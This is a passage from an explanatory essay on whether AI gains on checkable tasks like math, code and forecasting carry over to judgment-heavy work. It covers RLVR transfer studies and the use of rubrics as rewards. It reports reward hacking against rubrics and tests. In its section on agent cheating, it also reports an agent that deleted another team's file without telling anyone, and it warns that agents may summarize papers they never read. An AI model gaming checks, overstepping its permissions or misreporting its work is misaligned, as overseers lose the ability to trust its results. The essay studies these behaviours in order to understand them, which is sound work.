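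That doesn't prove that checkability is the cause. Developers can train models on old questions whose answers are known, but models' general improvement could also have made them better at forecasting. De Neufville's explanation is closer to general improvement. He had doubted that models could produce new insights, and changed his mind partly because they began to solve open problems in mathematics. In medicine, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that much of the system's gain came from better underlying models, which Microsoft's method then amplified. Those models came from several companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

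It would also help to compare tasks from the same field that differ only in how easy the answer is to check. For example, researchers could ask a model to predict whether a tram line will open on time, and then to advise the city on whether to build it. Or they could ask it to diagnose an 85-year-old's tumor, and then to advise on whether to operate. If AI matched experts on the predictions and diagnoses but not on the advice, that would be much stronger evidence for verifier's law than the forecasting or medical results.

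### Code that works and code that people accept

Programming has a similar divide. A project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, needs code that passes the tests and that other people can read and safely change later. The maintainer might reject a fix that passes every test but copies 200 lines from elsewhere in the program, because anyone correcting a mistake in those lines would have to do it in two places.

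In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators rejected some working web games because their graphics fell short of professional standards. A test of whether the games worked would have counted them as successes.

The best-known measure of AI's skill at software is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models' horizon doubled every four months on the original tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that those tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of the work people do.

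Horizons look much shorter on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal use of AI, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's models reached 80% only on tasks that take a person up to about 12 minutes, compared with more than six hours in the benchmark estimate.

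The true ratio may be smaller for two reasons, both of which Naam discusses. The benchmark figures are estimates converted from a general index of AI capability, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them can't be done as described, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Even a much smaller ratio would mean a large gap within technical work, where AI is supposed to be strongest. Some of what looks like weak judgment may be difficulty with vague instructions and missing context.

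### Why the gap is hard to size

METR tried to measure judgment more directly in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. They rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

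These ratings and the time horizon are measured in different units, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Results on the philosophy test are also hard to interpret, because when a model disagrees with human ratings of an argument, either the model or the raters may have misjudged it. METR (2026) had included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5.

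Scores on judgment-heavy work can also depend on how the work is judged. Anthropic's table includes AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that is scored both with a rubric and with an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons.

| Model | Rubric | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

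Opus 5.5 comes fourth by the rubric and first by Elo. It scores slightly below Gemini 4 Carbon on the rubric but leads it by 189 Elo points, which on the usual scale means it should win about three quarters of their direct comparisons. The two measures therefore rank these models in opposite order for office work. Mazeika and colleagues had a similar problem with rubrics when they built the Remote Labor Index. Some work met the listed criteria but wasn't up to professional standards, especially in design, so they had evaluators judge each project as a whole.

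Their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. When evaluators compared two AI agents' work, with a tie as the third option, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. This suggests that they could tell better work from worse, but much less consistently than you might infer from the 94.4%. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex, so the 41.3% may be less certain than the original 2.5%.

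Checking by hand is also slow. When three evaluators each spend an average of 11.4 minutes per project, scoring one agent on 230 projects takes about 130 hours of work. Good tests of checkable work are getting expensive too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that models had nearly exhausted even its expanded set of tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

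Even the existing time horizons are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability.

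How good AI is at checkable work depends partly on whether the user can check it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test that repeatedly asks each model the same easy questions, such as school arithmetic. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer to a question was enough. When every answer to a question had to be correct, the best model scored 92.4%. A user who can recognize a right answer can keep asking until one appears, but other users have to rely on the first answer they get.

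## Whether training on mathematics and code improves open-ended work

Outside researchers don't know what the leading models were trained on, so they train small models themselves to test whether skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other work.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had only been pretrained. They used the same algorithm and number of prompts (5,000) for each copy, and varied only the type of prompt and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier that checked the final answer or a reward model that scored the whole reply.

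They then tested each copy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on two conversation tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both conversation tests, another language model compares the copy's replies with an older GPT-4 model's, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the copy wins.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
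| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, about 45% of the 56.9-point gain from training on chat. On Arena-Hard, the gain was about 71% of that from training on chat. Training on mathematics also raised the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming.

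Training on more checkable data did not close the remaining gap. Other researchers had earlier trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same starting model on 230,000 web questions, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues' model scored 34.8 after training on 1,000 chat requests.

### Why the spillover is lopsided

Suppose two replies to a probability problem both end in the right answer, but one explains it clearly and the other rambles. The verifier gives both a reward of 1, so training doesn't favor the clear one. A reward model scores the whole reply, so it can give the two different scores. That ability matters more when replies can differ in more ways. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems and 12.7 points when they were web questions.

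More surprisingly, chat training nearly matched mathematics training on mathematics, with a difference of only 3 problems out of 500 on MATH500. Only 4.4% of the chat requests, or about 220, were about mathematics or statistics, and the reward model had no answer key. Errors of reasoning fell from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0% after chat training and 19.6% after mathematics training, so the copies had learned more than how to present their answers properly.

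The likely explanation is that the starting model could already do much of the mathematics, but not reliably. On recent exams from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, it solved 7.7% of the problems on a typical attempt, but 33.3% at least once in 32 attempts. Training that makes a model work more carefully could bring out this ability whatever the subject. Yin and colleagues also suggest that a good reward model may partly reward correct reasoning, because people tend to prefer correct answers. In line with the first explanation, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

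If so, the near-tie may disappear with longer training. Each copy wrote about 61,000 answers, while DeepSeek's first reasoning run used about 5.3 million. Once training has made full use of a model's existing abilities, a verifier may be much more useful for developing harder ones. On the AIME papers, mathematics training reached 14.3% and chat training 11.7%, which hints at this advantage, but with only 90 problems the difference could be luck.

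### Learning to reply

A model straight out of pretraining converses poorly for reasons that have little to do with judgment. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the starting model's replies ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. Almost any training that teaches a model to answer the question and stop will help it win many more head-to-head comparisons.

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger Qwen model and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. This is how much of the gain from chat training each model got from mathematics training with a verifier:

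| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% |

In the Llama model, mathematics training raised AlpacaEval only from 20.8 to 23.3. The model also learned little mathematics, so it had less skill to transfer to other tasks. But the gain was smaller even relative to the mathematics learned. For each point gained on MATH500, AlpacaEval rose by about 3.1 points in the smaller Qwen model and only 0.8 in Llama. The models people use can already hold a conversation, so the Llama result is probably a better guide to how more mathematics training would affect them. However, it comes from a single small model of a different family, and Yin and colleagues repeated only one of their training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

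The conversation scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the chat-trained copy's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained copy's fell from 29.9 to 8.9, though the chat-trained copy still scored higher. Chat training had an advantage in this comparison because its reward model and the judges both predict which reply people would prefer.

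Preferred replies aren't necessarily wise. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf AI judges undervalue expert human writing relative to fluent text from models. A judge also can't know how advice about leaving a job would have turned out. Even the 71% is therefore a share of the gain in how much the replies were liked.

### Why other experiments disagree

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) concluded that the reasoning that models learn through RLVR does not carry over well to open-ended tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.5 on AlpacaEval before any of this training, 35.4 after RLVR on mathematics, and 54.0 when Bhaskar and colleagues instead trained it on chat requests with a reward model. The gain from mathematics was therefore about 62% as large as the gain from chat training. This figure is rough because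 the two training recipes differed, but it is close to what Yin and colleagues found. Bhaskar and colleagues call the mathematics result poor because they compare it with chat training, though it would look impressive compared with the starting model.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a 3-billion-parameter model. Mathematics training raised the model's average on five open-ended tests from 9.6 to 22.6, and training on open-ended requests raised it to 31.1. Training on those requests with random rewards raised it only to 11.0, so reinforcement learning needs a meaningful reward to produce such gains.

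The effect on other abilities also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not improved at other tasks. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in different ways. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four tests of other abilities, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, from 45.7 to 53.2. Supervised training to imitate a stronger model's solutions lowered it to 29.0 or 21.1, depending on the style of solution. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own answers, changed its internal workings and word choice much less than supervised training did. Many math-trained models learned by imitation, so their failure to improve at other tasks is weak evidence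 about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found almost no transfer from training on mathematics and code to professional knowledge. They compared 18 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on a group of tests that mostly covered law, finance and medicine. A small model that the researchers trained on 40,000 mathematics problems gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else.

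That small model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may have had little general skill left to gain. When Hu and colleagues started from a Llama model instead, mathematics training raised its other scores by 1.4 points. They also trained the small model directly on 40,000 questions from knowledge-heavy subjects, and it got worse at tests of such subjects too. It may have lacked the necessary knowledge, which reinforcement learning cannot supply if the model never produces the right answer.

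Researchers disagree even about whether mathematics training improves programming. Yin and Hu both found that it did, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that it helped with puzzles and often made programming worse. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers a possible reason for such differences. In its experiments, training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, code and science, while performance on logic, simulation and tables improved mainly with direct training. The second group is rarer in pretraining data, so models may have less existing skill for other training to bring out.

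Some of the transfer in published results is an artifact of scoring. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a model ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before RLVR, and afterward puts the letter B in the answer box it learned to use for mathematics. A scoring program that checks only the box marks the first reply wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions, a program of this kind measured a gain of 30.6 points, while Lyu's program, which also counted answers in the text, measured 9.8. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared when answers in the text were counted. Almost none did for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe. Conversation tests avoid this mistake because the judge reads the whole reply.

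### What models can lose

Training on checkable answers can also make a model worse at other tasks, such as giving advice, where knowing when to say "I don't know" matters a great deal. If a verifier gives 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, guessing is the better strategy.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on factual questions. An ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model left 2,492 questions unanswered, a version trained to imitate long reasoning left 76, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy stayed at about 17% on the questions that all three tried, so the reasoning models answered far more often without being more accurate on those questions. Nearly all of the increase in answering was present after imitation training alone. *Decoupling Reasoning and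 Confidence* (2026), by contrast, found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards itself made a model more overconfident, even as it improved the model's accuracy on mathematics.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning training leads models to make up more facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found a sharp increase on three tests after such training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models generally made up less after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, while models given only one of the two made up more.

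*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that rewarding a medical model only for correct final answers raised its rating for correctness by 0.60 but lowered its rating for backing up claims with evidence by 0.43, a loss that an overall score would hide. Adding a reward for evidence raised the evidence rating from 2.82 to 4.55 and left correctness almost unchanged. Developers can therefore prevent this kind of loss if they notice it and have some way to score the missing quality.

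Critics also blame RLVR for making models repetitive. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that RLVR improves a model's first attempt but often lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, mostly because training continues for too long. For writing, other stages of training seem to reduce variety more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 by how much their 16 answers to each prompt differed in meaning. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original variety, while those that first went through supervised and preference training kept 34% or 38%.

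But the varied stories weren't better. Stories from the fully trained versions beat the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, while those from versions with only reinforcement learning beat them about half the time. Karouzos and colleagues point out that nothing in that training rewarded good stories. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Bhaskar and colleagues, where the Qwen model's score on a creative writing test rose from 39.1 to 53.2 after training on mathematics, almost matching the chat-trained copy's 54.0. The two teams used different models, tests and judges, and nobody has worked out which of these explains the difference.

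### From small models to the frontier

Some researchers expect practice on checkable tasks to improve other skills, but less efficiently. In a comment on LessWrong, Pfau guessed that a model would need 3 to 10 times as many examples if it practiced on a checkable task instead of a similar task that no program can check. For example, it might practice olympiad problems to get better at saying which of two proofs is clearer. Pfau added that the factor wouldn't really be constant, because practice on a narrow subject has diminishing returns.

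Nobody has measured this for closely related tasks. For conversation, which is much further from mathematics, the guess looks too optimistic. General-Reasoner-4B used 230 times as many prompts as the smallest chat run and still scored lower on AlpacaEval. If progress levels off, no amount of checkable practice would be enough.

It is unclear how these effects change in much larger models. When Yin and colleagues doubled the size of their model, training on mathematics produced a similar or smaller share of the conversational gain. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more on the subjects they practiced, without a matching gain elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few very large models for which such comparisons exist. Tu and colleagues found that it left 81 factual questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek's earlier chat model. On questions both models tried, R1 answered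 34.6% correctly and the earlier model 27.5%. R1's confidence also matched its accuracy better. But DeepSeek trained R1 with reward models as well as verifiers, so the improvement can't be credited to checkable tasks.

The same problem affects every leading model, because companies keep their mix of training tasks secret. They can also combine the two kinds of training with little loss of performance. When Yin and colleagues trained a copy on mathematics first and chat second, it reached 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, better than either kind alone. A model that is good at both mathematics and conversation may therefore have been trained on both. Anthropic's claim that all the abilities it measures follow the same curve, and Amodei's report of "substantial generalization", could be accurate even if training on checkable tasks contributed little to open-ended work. To find out, a company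 could train two copies of a frontier model, leave mathematics and code out of one copy's reinforcement learning, and ask experts to compare the two copies' work on tasks that call for judgment.

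## Whether judgment can be broken into checkable parts

If skill at mathematics carries over only partly to open-ended work, developers can try to make that work checkable by breaking the judgment of it into a rubric of smaller questions. A language model can answer these fairly reliably. It can check whether a page of medical advice recommends a safe dose, for example, even though no program can determine whether the page as a whole is good.

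Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, typically with seven or eight criteria. It labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and these labels determined the weights. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge model decided which criteria each answer met. In the simplest version,

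reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

GRPO then made the higher-scoring answers more likely, as it does in RLVR. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case in which the rubric's only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 over the first four hours. Recommending the safe dose is one of seven criteria. With the weights used in training, an answer that applied the formula and cited the patient's figures but recommended all 780 would still earn about a third of the marks.

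### What rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. Their best model scored up to 31% higher than one trained with a judge that just gave each answer a mark out of ten. The best model's judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, instead of using the weighted sum.

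Much of the gain may also have come from the reference answers. In a follow-up experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, giving the judge different kinds of help:

| What the judge had besides the question | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
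| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those written by a model that had a good answer to work from.

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, let a 32-billion-parameter model grade its own answers against the physicians' criteria. After the model trained on 4,000 of the easier conversations, its score on the 1,000 hardest rose from 14.7% to 50.0%, ahead of GPT-5's 46.2%. Its answers became more complete, but also longer and less clear.

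By 2026 the method had spread well beyond medicine. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics that guide models through long tasks and rubrics that models write for themselves. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training raised a small model's score on a writing test from 49.2 to 64.6. Two judge models that never saw the rubrics preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every comparison, but in medicine they preferred the untrained model.

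### Two letters with the same score

A rubric could go wrong in medicine. Suppose a scan finds a 7-millimeter spot on a woman's lung. She is frightened and writes to ask her doctor whether to cancel her trip to her daughter's wedding. A model has written the rubric for the reply from the instruction "explain this scan result to the patient".

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
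| Says what the scan found | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the chance that it is cancer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says when the next scan will be | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Acknowledges that she may be frightened | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains medical terms | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives a number to call | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lists symptoms to watch for | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Advises against smoking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 22 | 22 |

Letter A begins by telling her to go to the wedding. It then says that about 99 in 100 spots like hers are harmless, and that a second scan in six months will show whether hers is growing. Letter B opens with survival rates for lung cancer and a list of symptoms that includes coughing up blood. The 1-in-100 figure comes in the sixth paragraph, followed by a sentence of sympathy and advice to stop smoking, though she has never smoked.

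Both letters score 0.88, but Letter B is clearly worse. The order of its facts will terrify her before it reassures her, and the score doesn't reflect this because the rubric checks each fact separately. Letter B also includes survival rates, which were rightly left out of Letter A. It never answers her question, because the rubric came from an instruction that didn't include what she wanted to know.

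A doctor who read Letter B could add a criterion against survival rates and another about the wedding. But the next letter might go wrong differently, and listing everything a letter should leave out is much harder than listing what it should include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified about 13,000 criteria from medical and science rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%.

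### What training does to a rubric

A flawed rubric does more damage when a model trains on it, because training pushes the model toward the easiest way to earn marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by scoring medical answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set covers the details of each case, much like the rubrics used in training. The other covers whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care. Training raised the first score from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered the second from 54.1 to 26.0.

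The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. The answer met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long text.

A reminder to drink water can earn as much reward as a correct decision about whether someone needs an ambulance, and it is far easier to write. To test how much this mattered, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and had the judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore gain about six points by making both changes.

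They then kept the goals of the criteria but changed how marks added up. The new rubric grouped related criteria, and an answer earned a group's marks only if it met every criterion in the group and did nothing that defeated their purpose, such as delaying urgent care. The score for the main decision rose from 26.0 to 36.8, with no loss on details. Asking the judge for one overall mark based on the original list worked about as well, at 36.7, which may help explain why Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results that way. Limiting answers to half the length hardly helped.

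Even so, 36.8 is well below the untrained model's 54.1. Marks still add up across groups, so extra material raises the total. The untrained model wasn't better in every respect, because its cautious answers left out many details. But a worried parent would probably prefer a short answer that gets the main decision right.

The judge model adds its own errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the answer's true quality, plus random noise, plus a bias toward features such as length, flattery and claims in the answer that it is good. As with verifiers, the bias is more dangerous than the noise because the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

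*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used three stronger models to check the criteria that a weak judge had newly begun to mark as met, at intervals during training on medical tasks. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a strong judge, the share they all rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

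However, a strong judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After a model was trained with a strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred its medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The judges were all AI models, so they may share mistakes that a panel of doctors would catch.

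Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the model never trains against one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and fixes flaws in a rubric before training starts. Both make a rubric harder to exploit, but neither can teach a model to recognize that the patient was really asking about a wedding.

### Training without a judge

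Another method needs only questions and good reference answers, without a rubric or a judge. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model write out its reasoning, then measure how likely it is to produce the reference answer. The model gets a reward if that probability is higher than it would be with no reasoning.

Most words in an answer are easy to predict, so a simple average would reward reasoning that doesn't help with the hard words. The best-performing version weights each word by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it without reasoning. A word with a probability of 90% gets a weight of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 2% gets about 3.9. In the reference answer "The peace treaty failed because neither side trusted the inspectors", "inspectors" would count far more than "the".

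Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200,000 questions and answers. Over nine tests, it averaged about 10 points higher than a model trained only to imitate the same answers. On school mathematics, its score rose from 29 to 76. But most of the nine tests have answers a program can check, and the gain was under one point both on following instructions and on a test of common misconceptions. So the method can train a model on answers that no program can check, but there is little evidence yet that it makes the model better at that kind of work.

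The credit a model gets also depends on who wrote the reference answers. Two good doctors might write very different letters to the same patient, and the model would get credit only for reasoning that led toward the letter in the training set.

### How often agents cheat

Models also exploit checks on ordinary tasks after training. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

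The rates differ enormously. These come from Gray Swan's page and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
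| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All the leading companies train their models with reinforcement learning, so the low rates suggest that it doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The best models might still cheat more in other settings, because cheating also depends on what an agent predicts will be accepted.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models with more than 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The share was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, and still 34% among those that saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's attempt.

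Users may discover that an AI cheated on a programming task when the program fails. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that cheating could mislead users on tasks where success is hard to verify. An agent writing a literature review might summarize papers it hasn't opened, and the summary could still look good.

### Jobs turned into separate tasks

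Employers broke jobs into checkable parts long before developers used rubrics to train models. In 2006 Indiana hired IBM to help automate its welfare system under a ten-year contract worth more than a billion dollars. Until then, one caseworker had handled each family's case from start to finish. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes in *Automating Inequality* (2018) how the new system divided cases into tasks, such as processing a document or returning a call, and sent each task to whichever worker was free. Targets for fast decisions gave staff a reason to close cases early.

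A missing signature could now count as a failure to cooperate, and no worker knew the family well enough to recognize a simple mistake. Eubanks reports that the state denied more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before. Some of that increase may have had other causes, but the state judged the system a failure and canceled the contract in 2009.

Human graders in Texas already used rubrics to mark written answers on state school tests, which made it easy for a program to take over in 2024. According to the *Texas Tribune*, officials expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary graders instead of about 6,000, and had people recheck roughly a quarter of the answers. Such programs can give nearly the same scores as human graders on ordinary essays and still be easy to fool. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with some of his students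 to build a program that generates grammatical nonsense, and commercial grading programs gave its essays high marks.

Splitting up a job can also work well, as in legal document review. A lawsuit may require a company to search millions of emails for those relevant to the case. Lawyers mark a sample of the emails as relevant or not, and a program learns to sort the rest. A study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) found that such systems could identify more of the relevant documents than human reviewers did, with far fewer irrelevant ones. An American federal court approved the use of such systems in 2012.

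Sorting emails one at a time loses a little context. An email that says only "as we agreed on Tuesday" may matter a great deal to someone who knows what happened on Tuesday. But lawyers can check a random sample of the program's decisions, and they still read the relevant emails together when they build their case, whereas in Indiana nobody was responsible for considering the parts together.

### When checklists beat experts

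Breaking a judgment into parts sometimes works as well as leaving it whole, or better, because people are often bad at combining facts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did about as well or better in all but one study. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 such comparisons in medicine and psychology and found the experts clearly ahead in only eight.

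The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a crude formula, which adds up the relevant factors with equal weights, often predicted outcomes better than experts could. Part of the reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same case, while an expert's judgment may change from one day to another.

This is a serious argument for rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found something similar in AI judges, which picked the better of two medical answers more often when they had a rubric. But the formulas Meehl studied had two advantages that a rubric for a doctor's letter lacks. Researchers could compare a formula's predictions with what happened and discard it if it didn't work, and the people in those studies weren't trying to raise their scores.

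Suppose half of all doctors' letters are careful, and that 80% of careful letters and 30% of careless ones include a phone number. A letter with a number then has a 73% chance of being careful, so checking for one is useful. If a model learns to put a phone number in every letter, the same check no longer helps distinguish its careful letters from its careless ones.

Meehl also saw that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Meehl's followers add that experts think they have found such exceptions far too often, and would usually do better to trust the formula. A patient who asks about a wedding is a similar exception, and anyone using a rubric needs to be able to notice it.

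In a study published in 2009, eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item surgical checklist, with checks such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists, it fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

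The list catches things that skilled people forget, and it leaves the operation to the surgeon. Its items also don't add up to a score, so a perfect sponge count can't make up for operating on the wrong patient. Developers could likewise use some criteria as conditions that an answer must meet before it can earn any reward. Letters A and B would probably both pass, so developers would still need another way to choose between them.

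## Which research fields AI speeds up most

Research mixes checkable work with judgment. A mathematician uses judgment to choose a problem, then writes a proof that a program can check. If AI helps most with work that can be checked, it should speed up mathematics more than history or political science. AI research should fall in between, because it has many scores to improve but also depends on judging which ideas are worth testing.

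### Proofs that nobody has read

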